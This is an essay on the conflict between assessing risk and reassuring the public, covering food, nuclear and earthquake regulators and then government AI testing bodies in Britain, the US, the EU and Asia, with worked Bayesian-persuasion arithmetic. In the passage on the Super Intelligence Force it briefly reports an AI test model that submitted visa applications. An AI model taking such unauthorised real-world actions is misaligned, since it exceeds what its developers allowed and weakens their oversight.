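# When one body must both assess AI risk and reassure the public about it

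## Assessing a risk and calming people about it are two jobs

Governments and companies employ specialists to find out how dangerous advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be. Much of this work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or will refuse to do once its developers have added safeguards. They focus on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Many of the organisations that run or oversee these tests also want the public to stay calm. A ministry may hope that citizens and firms will adopt the technology, and a company needs customers. The two aims are easy to reconcile when the results are good, but when the results are bad, someone has to choose between an accurate account and a soothing one. By then, the wish for calm may already have affected which tests the staff ran and how they wrote them up.

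Regulators of food, nuclear power and natural hazards met this problem long before AI bodies did, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Assessment, management and communication

*Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), the European Union's general food law, defines risk as a function of the probability and severity of a harmful health effect. In risk assessment, assessors identify the hazard, work out what harm it does, estimate people's exposure to it, and combine the results into a statement of the risk. Risk management means deciding what to do, and the law calls it "distinct from risk assessment" since managers also weigh policy alternatives and "other legitimate factors". Risk communication is the exchange of information and opinions among assessors, managers, businesses, academics and consumers, including an explanation of the findings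 and of the reasons for decisions. It means telling people about a risk so that they can judge it and act on it, and the definition does not include lowering their concern.

Advice on runny eggs illustrates the difference between assessing a risk, managing it and communicating it. The Food Standards Agency, the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, used to advise vulnerable people to avoid raw or lightly cooked eggs because infections with one type of Salmonella were high. After cases fell, the agency commissioned a new assessment from its advisory committee on microbiological safety. In 2016 the committee assessed the risk from British hen eggs produced under the Lion Code, a farm assurance scheme, as "very low". The agency made its management decision in October 2017, when it dropped its warning for eggs from the scheme, which covered more than 90% of UK production according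 to the announcement in IFST's *New advice on eating runny eggs*. The remaining task was to communicate the risk to cooks and parents. *Advice on safe storage, handling and use of eggs for catering* tells caterers that pregnant women and young children can safely eat Lion eggs runny. It adds that nobody can guarantee an egg is free of Salmonella, and that "very rare" contamination is different from a negligible risk.

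### Informing and reassuring

Honest information may leave people more worried or less. The new egg advice was good news and probably left many people less worried, but it still counts as informing because the answer could have gone the other way. The same agency had issued a warning in earlier years, when infections were high.

Someone who sets out to reassure people has decided in advance that they should come away calmer, and only has to find words that achieve this. A statement is reassurance, even if every word of it is true, when the speaker would have said much the same thing had the findings been worse.

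Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) argued for the informing approach during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Five rules for evidence communication*, and their first rule was "Inform, not persuade". The Communication Initiative summarises the approach as helping people understand the evidence and decide for themselves. But a researcher from the same Cambridge group, writing in Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?*, described a constant urge to cut out uncertainty because it "weakens the message". Campaigners who want to alarm people presumably feel the same urge.

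Over-reassurance is a calming statement stronger than the evidence held at the time supports. The committee had found a single outbreak associated with Lion Code eggs, a small one in 2009. Since 2016, the Food Standards Agency has counted at least two, each with more than 100 cases. The yearly total of egg-related cases had not changed significantly, and the agency's risk managers concluded that the 2016 assessment needed no update. The later outbreaks don't make the 2017 advice over-reassuring, but they are relevant to judging anything the agency has told the public since it learned of them.

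### Where a duty to reassure comes from

A reassurance duty is any written or unwritten expectation that a body will lower public concern, whatever it finds. Few people would describe it that way, so readers have to recognise it by where it comes from.

A written objective can give one body both jobs. Food Standards Australia New Zealand, the two countries' joint food-standards body, exists to secure a high standard of public health protection. In the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's 2018 compilation of the *Food Standards Australia New Zealand Act 1991*, the first goal listed under that objective is "a high degree of consumer confidence in the quality and safety of food". Another is adequate information, so that consumers can make informed choices. These goals are compatible while the food is safe, but the list has no rule for cases where adequate information would lower confidence.

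The wording of a public confidence goal can make it more or less dangerous. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power, made "Increase public confidence" a performance goal in its *Strategic Plan* for 2000 to 2005. It mostly meant confidence in itself as a regulator, which an agency can earn by publishing bad news. It promised to be candid about reactor incidents and ranked safety above every other goal. But it also wanted the public increasingly to recognise that its actions kept them adequately protected and would continue to do so, and a future finding about reactors might contradict that. The next edition of the plan listed openness among its goals instead and treated public trust as something the goals together support. Confidence later returned as *Strategic Goal 3*, "Inspire stakeholder confidence in the NRC", which again meant confidence in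 the regulator rather than in the reactors.

Even without a written goal to reassure the public, people who assess risk can see that public alarm would hurt their employer if its parent body's plans for growth depend on public trust. James Schlesinger, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an industry audience in October 1971 that the pace of nuclear development depended on a safe product and on "public confidence in that product". The speech appears in Walker and Wellock (2010), *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, which the regulator's own history staff wrote. Schlesinger also warned the audience not to expect the commission to fight the industry's battles, so the speech was hardly an order to reassure the public. Still, the staff who judged reactor safety worked inside the same commission, much as some government AI testers now work inside departments that want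 the AI industry to grow.

In a crisis, a minister, chief executive or senior official may expect the body to reassure the public. British ministers, for example, wanted people to keep eating beef during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. Another example is L'Aquila in central Italy, where months of small tremors had unsettled residents by March 2009. A laboratory technician who measured radon gas as a hobby then told the authorities that a strong earthquake was possible within a week, and the warning leaked. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national civil protection department, called a meeting of the Major Risks Commission, an expert panel, in the city on 31 March. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) reports that the participants admitted the meeting's main purpose was to discuss ways of reassuring the population. Bertolaso had described it on the telephone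 as a "media operation", according to Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial*. Before the experts met, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told the media that the tremors posed "no danger", according to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 308 people.

### Two neighbouring conflicts

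A duty to reassure the public is different from a mandate to promote an industry while regulating it, though the two are easy to confuse. The Atomic Energy Commission is the standard example of such a mandate. In a 1954 law, Congress instructed it to continue the weapons programme, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock judge that these functions "proved to be incompatible" within one agency. President Gerald Ford signed the act dividing the commission on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate Energy Research and Development Administration began work the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

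Another related case is an assessor paid by those it assesses, such as a credit-rating agency hired by the company whose bonds it rates. The pressure on the agency comes from fear of losing a client, and the client may want a good rating for reasons that have nothing to do with the public.

Either conflict can exist without a duty to reassure the public. That duty can also exist without them, as it did at Italy's civil protection department, which had no earthquake industry to promote and no paying client to keep. More often the pressures occur together, and public calm is a means to sales or growth. Anyone who blames a failure on the wish for calm therefore has to show that this wish, and not one of the other pressures, caused it. The remedies also differ. The merits of splitting an agency are much disputed, but removing a promotional mandate would have changed nothing in L'Aquila.

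### Telling distortion from honest error

Wanting to keep the public calm can distort a body's risk assessment, its disclosure of the results, or its choice of what to study. Each distortion leaves different traces, and an investigator needs to rule out innocent explanations for them.

| What the pressure distorts | What would count as evidence | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment: staff reach a milder finding than their data support | Caveats vanish between draft and final text; a summary goes further than the data; the conclusion is older than the work | Genuine disagreement among experts; careless editing |
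| Disclosure: the finding is sound, but the public hears it late, in part or in softened words | Internal and public statements of the same date do not match | Time needed to check a result; an information hazard, meaning harm from publishing a true finding, such as help to an attacker |
| The research agenda: nobody looks where bad news is likely | Managers refuse, delay or defund tests that their staff wanted and could have run | A small budget; more urgent work elsewhere |

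A single assessment that understates a risk is weak evidence that the wish to reassure the public influenced it, because honest assessors working under uncertainty will make mistakes in both directions. A long run of mistakes that all understate the risk is more suspicious. The evidence is stronger still if there is a record from the time, such as a letter, minutes or a recorded call, in which someone ties a choice in the assessment to how the public would react.

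The last years of the Atomic Energy Commission provide evidence of uneven quality for all three rows. By the late 1960s, the commission's safety advisers feared that a large reactor could lose its cooling water and melt, and that the molten fuel might then break through the building meant to contain it. Safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling systems, with which engineers had very little experience. The commission had planned an experimental reactor to study this kind of accident, but it diverted money from the project to the fast breeder, a new reactor type it considered a national priority, over the objections of its regulatory staff and its advisory committee. The tests were delayed. Walker and Wellock describe enthusiasm for the breeder as the motive, and also mention weak management and a change of design. The case is good evidence that promotion took money from safety research,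 but it does little to show that anyone wanted to avoid frightening results.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers heated a model core 9 inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The result was far from conclusive, because the model differed from a real reactor in many respects (a real core was 144 inches long). The commission still tried to keep it from the public while a task force worked on the problem, and withheld it even from the congressional committee that oversaw the agency. Walker and Wellock judge that the commission rushed its response because it feared the problem would weaken public trust in reactor safety and delay licences for new plants. The commission seems to have wanted the public calm largely so that the industry could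 grow. The regulatory staff took the result seriously and wrote interim rules that in effect limited the heat reactors could generate.

The third episode began in 1972, when the commission ordered a study of the odds of a severe reactor accident from a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The final report came out in October 1975, after the split, and concluded that the risks of nuclear power were very small compared with those of fires, dam failures or air crashes. Critics complained that the data did not support the executive summary's claims about relative risks, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its full endorsement of that summary. A summary that goes beyond its data fits the first row of the table, but it could also come from honest overconfidence in a new method. We would need drafts or correspondence to decide between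 the two explanations.

At L'Aquila, there seems to have been a gap between what the experts discussed and what the public was told, but some of the excess calm was already in the experts' assessment. They had called a major earthquake unlikely, and Alexander quotes minutes in which one of them saw no reason to treat small shocks as precursors of a strong one. Residents heard that there was no danger. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that Giulio Selvaggi, one of the scientists at the meeting, later told an appeal court that the panel had looked at a map with the city in purple, the colour for the highest hazard.

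In 2012, a judge convicted six experts and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. The charge concerned misleading information, and Alexander stresses that it was not a failure to predict the earthquake, as is widely believed. Appeal judges cleared the six in 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence from six years to two, as Physics World reported. Italy's highest court upheld both outcomes, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015). Bertolaso was acquitted in a separate trial, according to ANSA's *Bertolaso acquitted in L'Aquila quake trial* (2016). These verdicts settle who committed a crime, but not the broader question of whether the wish for calm shaped what residents heard. The telephone call and the statement made before the meeting are strong evidence on that question, but the death toll is not evidence. Alexander warns against hindsight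 because a disaster seems inevitable once it has happened.

### The case for calming people

There is a serious argument for letting the body that assesses a risk also reassure people about it. Needless fear does harm, and the organisation that knows most about a hazard may be the best one to relieve that fear. The technician in L'Aquila warned of an earthquake probably centred on Sulmona, a town some 70 kilometres from the city. If people there had fled, they would have left their homes for an earthquake that struck somewhere else. Even a mild warning can do harm if it outlasts the reasons for it. When the egg advice changed, the industry's announcement, Egg Info's *New Government advice* (2017), welcomed the return of eggs' nutritional benefits to pregnant women and the elderly. The industry had a commercial interest in the change, but the point is fair.

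The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 better supports this view. Part of the core melted, and the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to worry that a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor vessel might explode. Some people had already left after the governor advised pregnant women and families with small children to go, and thousands more left as news of the bubble spread. About 144,000 people evacuated over five days. Harold Denton, the commission's senior official at the site, said at a late-night press conference that the bubble could conceivably become a hazard within days but posed no immediate threat. Walker and Wellock credit these assurances with curbing the alarm. The next day the commission established that the vessel held too little oxygen for the bubble to burn. Denton had calmed people while staying within the evidence and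 acknowledging the possible hazard, and it is hard to see who else could have done so with the same authority. This supports letting the expert body speak. It gives less support to expecting that body to reassure people whatever it finds, since Denton's assurance was useful only because it was sound.

The wish to calm the public can also make an agency stricter. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that the permitted radiation dose would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received it. Most specialists in radiation protection thought the real risk from nuclear plants was far smaller. The commission nonetheless proposed in June 1971 to cut permissible releases by a factor of about 100, partly for extra protection and partly to reassure the public. Industry representatives and radiation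 professionals protested. Many of the commission's critics were not reassured, because they doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

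## How AI bodies are given both jobs

Most of the public bodies that test frontier AI date from 2023 or later, and ministers explained at the time what they wanted from them. In some of these statements they promised to reassure the public, but more often they asked for growth or national leadership in AI. Those are different goals from reassurance, though they may put similar pressure on an assessor.

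### Britain promises peace of mind

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced a government AI Safety Institute that would test new models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that the responsible course was to confront the public's fears directly, and offered listeners "peace of mind that we will keep you safe". He also said of the risks, "I won't hide them from you."

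That day, the government published its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and Sunak described the most serious ones: chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyber-attacks, and the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI. He quoted the statement in which hundreds of AI experts had ranked the risk of extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he then told listeners that this was not a risk they needed to be "losing sleep over right now". He said he didn't want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen.

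Calling this over-reassurance would be harsh, because Sunak had just acknowledged the uncertainty and "right now" limits the claim. The sentence is also more advice about how to feel than an estimate of probability, so later evidence can hardly prove it wrong.

The timing is more of a problem, because Prime Minister Sunak told the public how to feel about the institute's work before most of it had begun. He used the phrase "peace of mind" three times. On one of those occasions, shortly after announcing the institute, he told the British people they should have peace of mind because the country was developing the world's most advanced protections. The institute did not yet exist. A government taskforce had spent a few months building what would become its core team, but nobody could know what years of testing would find.

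In his defence, he was asking people to trust the government's protections and did not claim that AI itself was harmless. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made much the same distinction when it sought confidence in itself as a regulator. A government can keep a promise to protect people while publishing bad news, as long as it acts on that news.

The UK government's press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, offered the public "peace of mind" that the country could enjoy AI's many benefits safely. This was a prediction, and part of the institute's job was to find out whether it was true. The press release also described loss of control as "the most unlikely but extreme risk", so the government was already assessing AI risk as it announced a new body to do that work.

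The press release was not an instruction to scientists, but anyone who joined the institute that winter could have read what the government had promised on its behalf. Supporters outside government also linked the institute's work to public confidence. Jean Innes, head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, welcomed the launch and said that to realise AI's benefits "our societies must be confident that risks are being addressed".

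### What the founding paper asks for

In November 2023, the science and technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented Parliament with a more detailed description of the design in the UK government policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. The paper gives the institute the mission to "minimise surprise", in Britain and elsewhere, from sudden, unexpected progress in AI. It does not promise peace of mind. A body with that mission does well when it delivers bad news early, and the paper accordingly describes evaluations as an early warning system.

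It also limits what anyone may conclude from a test. The institute does not run its evaluations to declare any system "safe", and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Evaluations might miss some capabilities or fail to establish that safeguards work, and the institute was to communicate these limits clearly. This passage is probably the best protection against over-reassurance in any of the British texts, because a minister who announced that the institute had declared a model safe would contradict the government's own paper.

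Few members of the public read policy papers, though, and the speech had suggested otherwise. In it, Sunak described an ultimate goal of a system in which countries and companies "ensure AI systems are safe before they are released". People who remember that line may take the release of a tested model as a sign that the government approved it, even if the institute says nothing false.

Ministers were open about promotion, writing that by improving safety the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI in this country". They didn't mention public fear in that sentence, and they sensibly put safety first, with adoption as its result. But people adopt a technology when they believe it is safe, so the sentence at least implies a wish for public confidence. The paper also has no rule for what to do if the institute's findings give people good reason to adopt AI more slowly,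 and Australia and New Zealand's food-safety goals have the same gap.

Ministers reduced the conflict when they turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the institute. The taskforce had three main jobs: researching safety, finding new uses for AI in public services, and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. Ministers gave the institute the safety research and left the other two jobs with policy staff in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This was a case of functional separation, which means giving assessment to people other than those who manage the risk or promote the product. The separation was modest because the institute stayed in the same department, under the same secretary of state. Ministers wrote that government evaluations should be "independent of commercial pressures", but they gave no similar assurance about pressure from ministers.

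The rules on disclosure are loose. The institute was to "appropriately share its findings" with policymakers, regulators, companies, foreign partners and the public, but the paper doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. It also made the work depend on companies providing their models voluntarily, since the institute was not a regulator and could not demand them.

Funding may have pushed staff the other way. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 budget each year for the rest of the decade if the institute could show a "continued requirement for that level of public funds". An institute that found AI to be harmless would have trouble showing this. Its staff therefore had a financial reason to find danger, and it isn't obvious whether this was stronger than their political reason to find none.

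### The British institute's present position

Ministers founded the institute through a policy paper, not an act of Parliament, and in February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI), again without legislation. A body set up this way depends on the government of the day for its mission and existence.

In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute still described itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its stated purpose is to understand the risks of advanced AI and find solutions, "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". That wording makes officials the main audience and, on paper at least, leaves out the public reassurance of 2023.

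The institute is also close to the prime minister's office. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, are both former AI advisers to the prime minister, and it lists "Backing from No. 10" among its resources. These ties allow a serious warning to reach the top of government quickly. They probably also help the institute's leaders judge which findings would be politically awkward. Neither effect is evidence that anyone has softened a result.

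### The United States asks for innovation

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) within the Department of Commerce. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science" in its title. Lutnick complained that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said CAISI "will evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while ensuring that commercial AI systems remain secure.

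The phrase "evaluate and enhance" combines assessment and promotion. CAISI is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also to serve as the industry's main point of contact in government, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. The British paper presents adoption as following from safety, whereas Lutnick's statement gives the centre commercial goals of its own.

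The statement contains no instruction to reassure the public, and it hardly mentions ordinary people, even as an audience to inform. CAISI therefore has a promotional mandate, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, but the comparison is only partial because the commission licensed reactors, while CAISI works through voluntary agreements. CAISI cannot approve a dangerous product, but it can still produce information that is too favorable to an American one.

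The mandate might also encourage alarm. Lutnick told CAISI to look for security flaws, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Staff who want to please their department have reason to be lenient with American models and severe with Chinese ones. An outside reader would have to compare the tests to see whether either has happened.

The closest thing to a promise of public confidence is a later announcement on NIST's news pages. It describes an initiative intended to ensure that the next generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence" and can act securely for its users. The announcement links confidence to security, and good security could lead to confidence. But the goal presupposes that wide adoption is the right outcome, which an open-minded assessor would not want to decide in advance.

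### A new name for the same technology

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directed officials across the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law permits, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. For now the new term has the old legal definition, and the president's science assistant had 60 days to propose an updated one to Congress.

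NIST quickly renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which staff last modified on 30 September, the day after the order. NIST's news pages have also begun to call the testing centre CAISSI, short for a name that begins "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards". The centre's name has included "Innovation" since June 2025, when the word replaced "Safety".

The new vocabulary could make warnings harder to express. In 2023 Sunak used "super intelligence" for the kind of AI that humanity might lose control of, which is close to how most researchers use the term. In federal documents it now also covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. Officials now need another term to warn about systems far more capable than people, and a statement that "super intelligence" is safe could refer to almost anything. There is no sign that this effect was intended.

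### A House bill with written duties

CAISI, like its British counterpart, began with a ministerial announcement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 16 June, would give the testing centre a basis in law by establishing a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. The center would measure the risks of AI systems, help companies and agencies exchange information about those risks, and ensure "continued leadership in the United States" in AI research, development and evaluation. The bill would therefore make both assessment and promotion legal duties, but not reassurance.

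The provisions on publication are more precise than anything in the British paper. The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to. Anything a developer gives the centre for its work is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre may not make it public without the developer's consent. No federal, state or local government may use this material to regulate the developer's related activities.

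These rules are understandable because cooperation is voluntary, and a company that feared headlines or fines might refuse to share anything. But a company could also use them to block publication of the details behind a bad result. If a Chinese developer has put a model's weights online for anyone to download and run, evaluators can test it without any private information from the developer, which leaves the consent rule nothing to protect. Under this bill, readers might well see fuller accounts of the faults in foreign models than of those in American ones, even if every evaluator were neutral.

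Bad news would be easier to share within the government. The director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, without going through the commerce secretary. The secretary would have to give two congressional committees a yearly report that covers new AI capabilities that may affect national or economic security. These are useful protections against a department that would rather ignore bad news, but they do less for citizens who want to judge the risk for themselves.

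The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. The draft authorises $20 million a year, less than a third of AISI's reported budget at recent exchange rates. The whole section would expire five years after enactment. A director who expects to need renewal from Congress has some reason to please legislators, whatever they want by then.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Donald Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials that does no testing itself. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) lists three other leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are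 also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

Trump asked the force in a social media post to coordinate federal work so that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. This is a request to promote AI, with a general promise of protection. He also asked the force to reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Such outreach can mean listening to people's worries or trying to dispel them, but he did not ask the force to lower public concern.

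The force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force agreed to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a further job, a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar incidents.

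None of these tasks is to reassure anyone, though this reading is provisional because the charter may contain more than reporters have described. The force's first public message was not reassuring either. Its leaders told AI companies that late notification and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Stan reports that they were responding to a test model from the AI company Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

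The setup still deserves some suspicion. Officials whose first task is to keep America ahead commissioned the risk report, and the advisers who will write it serve the same president. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them when the administration presented the renaming order and a voluntary accord with those companies. A report that found voluntary measures inadequate would therefore be unwelcome. Pressure to support a policy already chosen could distort an assessment even if nobody in the White House cared whether the public was calm.

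### Europe and East Asia

The European Union gave its main AI body legal powers from the start. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), helps enforce the AI Act of 2024 against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test models, so it doesn't need a company's goodwill to begin an inquiry, and the Commission can impose fines. The act also sets up a panel of independent experts who can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, so a warning can come from outside the Commission.

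The AI Act's purposes, set out in its first article, include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission also funds AI research and wants a stronger European industry. Reassuring the public isn't among the act's stated purposes, although readers may confuse "trustworthy" AI, which deserves trust, with AI that people happen to trust.

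South Korea's law goes further in that direction. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers both the development of AI and the creation of a foundation for trust, and its full title includes both aims. The act allows the science ministry to run an AI safety institute, whose field is protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and maintaining the basis of trust in a society that uses AI. The institute can serve both aims by finding faults early and seeing that companies fix them. But when a serious fault has no quick remedy, publishing it may protect people and also damage trust, and staff could reasonably read the law to mean that they should weigh one against the other. Of these laws, this one comes closest to creating a duty to reassure the public, though only by implication.

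Governments readily put AI safety testing in bodies that also promote technology, often because those bodies already employ the technical staff. Japan, for example, opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works to raise digital skills and improve cybersecurity. The agency's name doesn't prove that anyone there wants flattering results.

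### Who holds which job

The table shows the arrangements for six bodies, one of which exists only in a draft bill. "Unclear" means the founding texts and announcements discussed above do not settle the matter.

| Body | Who assesses | Who speaks to the public | Who decides on publication | Who sets the budget | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Its own staff | Ministers and the institute | Unclear; findings shared "appropriately" | The government | Written in the 2023 speech and press release; at most implied in the founding paper; absent from its current description. Promotion written in the paper |
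| CAISI (US) | Its own staff, within NIST | The commerce secretary and NIST | Unclear | Congress and the Department of Commerce | Absent from the 2025 statement; implied in one later initiative. Promotion written |
| Centre in the House draft (US) | Its own staff, within NIST | Unclear | The director, with developers' consent for information they supplied | Congress | Absent. Promotion written |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | The president's science advisers, for the first report | Trump and the force's leaders | Unclear | Unclear | Absent from the announced tasks. Promotion written |
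| AI Office (EU) | Its own staff, with alerts from independent experts | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | EU institutions | Absent. Promotion written |
| AI safety institute (South Korea) | Its own staff | The science ministry and the institute | Unclear | The government and legislature | Implied by the aim of maintaining trust. Promotion written |

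## Why an assessor who wants calm is hard to believe

Economists have modelled advice from interested parties since the early 1980s, and many of their findings apply to a body with a duty to reassure. In a typical model, a sender knows something that a listener does not and wants the listener to react in a particular way. The listener knows this and allows for it, so the sender often cannot get a true message across, even when the news is good.

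An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A public body examines possible hazards one at a time. Before it reports on each, people think there is a 40% chance of serious danger. They take burdensome but completely effective precautions whenever they put that chance above 20%. This threshold makes sense if the harm from facing a hazard unprotected is five times the burden of the precautions. The body finds out whether the danger is real, but either way it would like people to stay calm and skip the precautions.

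### A message that never changes

Suppose the body always announces that there is "no cause for concern". Out of 100 cases, 40 are dangerous and 60 are safe, and people hear the same words in all of them. They can work out what to believe with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They take the share of cases that are dangerous and come with a calm message, and divide it by the share of all cases that come with one:

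(1 × 0.4) ÷ (1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.4

The 1s are the probabilities of hearing the message in a dangerous case and in a safe one. Because they are equal, people's belief that the case is dangerous stays at 40%. People take precautions in all 100 cases, including the 60 in which the reassurance was true.

A promise from the body to be honest wouldn't change people's minds. If they believed it, they would drop their precautions whenever they heard a calm message, so the body would want to send one in dangerous cases too, and people can foresee this. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker can make a false one as easily as a true one.

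### A rule that binds in advance

The body does better if it can commit itself to a rule that everyone knows and that it cannot break later. It will want to give the calm message in all 60 safe cases and in as many dangerous ones as people will tolerate. They stay calm only if the chance of danger is 20% or less, which means at least four safe cases for every dangerous one. With 60 safe cases, the body can therefore add 15 dangerous ones, or 37.5% of the 40:

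(0.375 × 0.4) ÷ (0.375 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.2

People now hear the calm message 75% of the time. It is false one time in five, and they skip the precautions knowing this.

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain the same arithmetic with a prosecutor and a judge. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome. The investigation that wins the most convictions always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when the defendant is innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor planned the investigation to win convictions.

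The prosecutor cannot distort or hide a result once it is known, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call a key assumption. A body that tests for hazards could achieve the same effect by choosing a test that misses 37.5% of serious dangers and then publishing every result faithfully. A promise to publish everything is therefore weaker protection than it seems if the same body also picks the tests.

The binding rule benefits only the body, which gets the calm it wants. The public is no better off on average. If each precaution counts as a loss of 1 and each unprotected hazard as a loss of 5, the public's total loss was 100 when the body always said "calm", because people took precautions 100 times. Under the rule, they take precautions only 25 times but meet 15 hazards unprotected, so the total is still 100 (25 + 75). An honest body would have reduced it to 40.

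The arrangement is also fragile because the calm message leaves people exactly at their threshold for taking precautions, so a sensible body would allow some margin. If people suspected that the test missed 40% of dangers instead of 37.5%, their belief that there was a danger after a calm message would be 16 ÷ 76, or about 21%, and they would go back to taking precautions every time.

Real commitments are rarely absolute. In an example from *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a leader designs a central bank's official report, but the bank may be under influence and release whatever message the leader likes. A firm has to decide how much to invest without knowing which kind of report it has read. Suppose, in the hazard example, that a minister replaces one report in five with a calm message. People then get a calm message in 20% of dangerous cases whatever the body's own test finds, so the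 test can miss only about 22% of dangers before people stop listening (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.22 is roughly 0.375). If the minister replaces more than 37.5% of reports, no test is strict enough. A government that sometimes interferes therefore needs more rigorous scientists than one that never does if it wants people to believe them.

*A Model of PO Management* (2014) finds that insulating a government's assessors fully from politics may not be the best policy for citizens. In its model of governments that meddle in their own information-gathering agencies, biased information gathering can restrain a government from simply imposing the policy it favoured at the outset. Secrecy, however, is never the best policy for citizens in the model.

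### An outside check

Now go back to the body that always says "calm", and let independent testers examine the same hazards. They announce any danger they find and never raise a false alarm. If they stay silent, people can reason from the silence. To bring belief down to 20%, the testers have to expose at least 25 of the 40 dangers, which is 62.5%:

((1 − 0.625) × 0.4) ÷ ((1 − 0.625) × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.2

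The testers, rather than the body, have made the official message believable. People would be just as calm if the body had closed and only the testers remained. But they need to know that the testers looked for problems, because silence from someone who never ran a test is not evidence of anything.

The testers have to expose more of the dangers if they also raise false alarms. If they raise one in every ten safe cases, only 54 safe cases are left among those with no alarm. No more than 13.5 dangerous cases can then remain among them, so the testers have to expose about 66% of the dangers.

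The table gives the results for 100 cases. The outside testers in it raise no false alarms.

| Arrangement | Chance of danger when people hear only calm | Times people take precautions | Hazards met unprotected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body always says "calm" | 40% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Body follows the binding rule | 20% | 25 | 15 | 100 |
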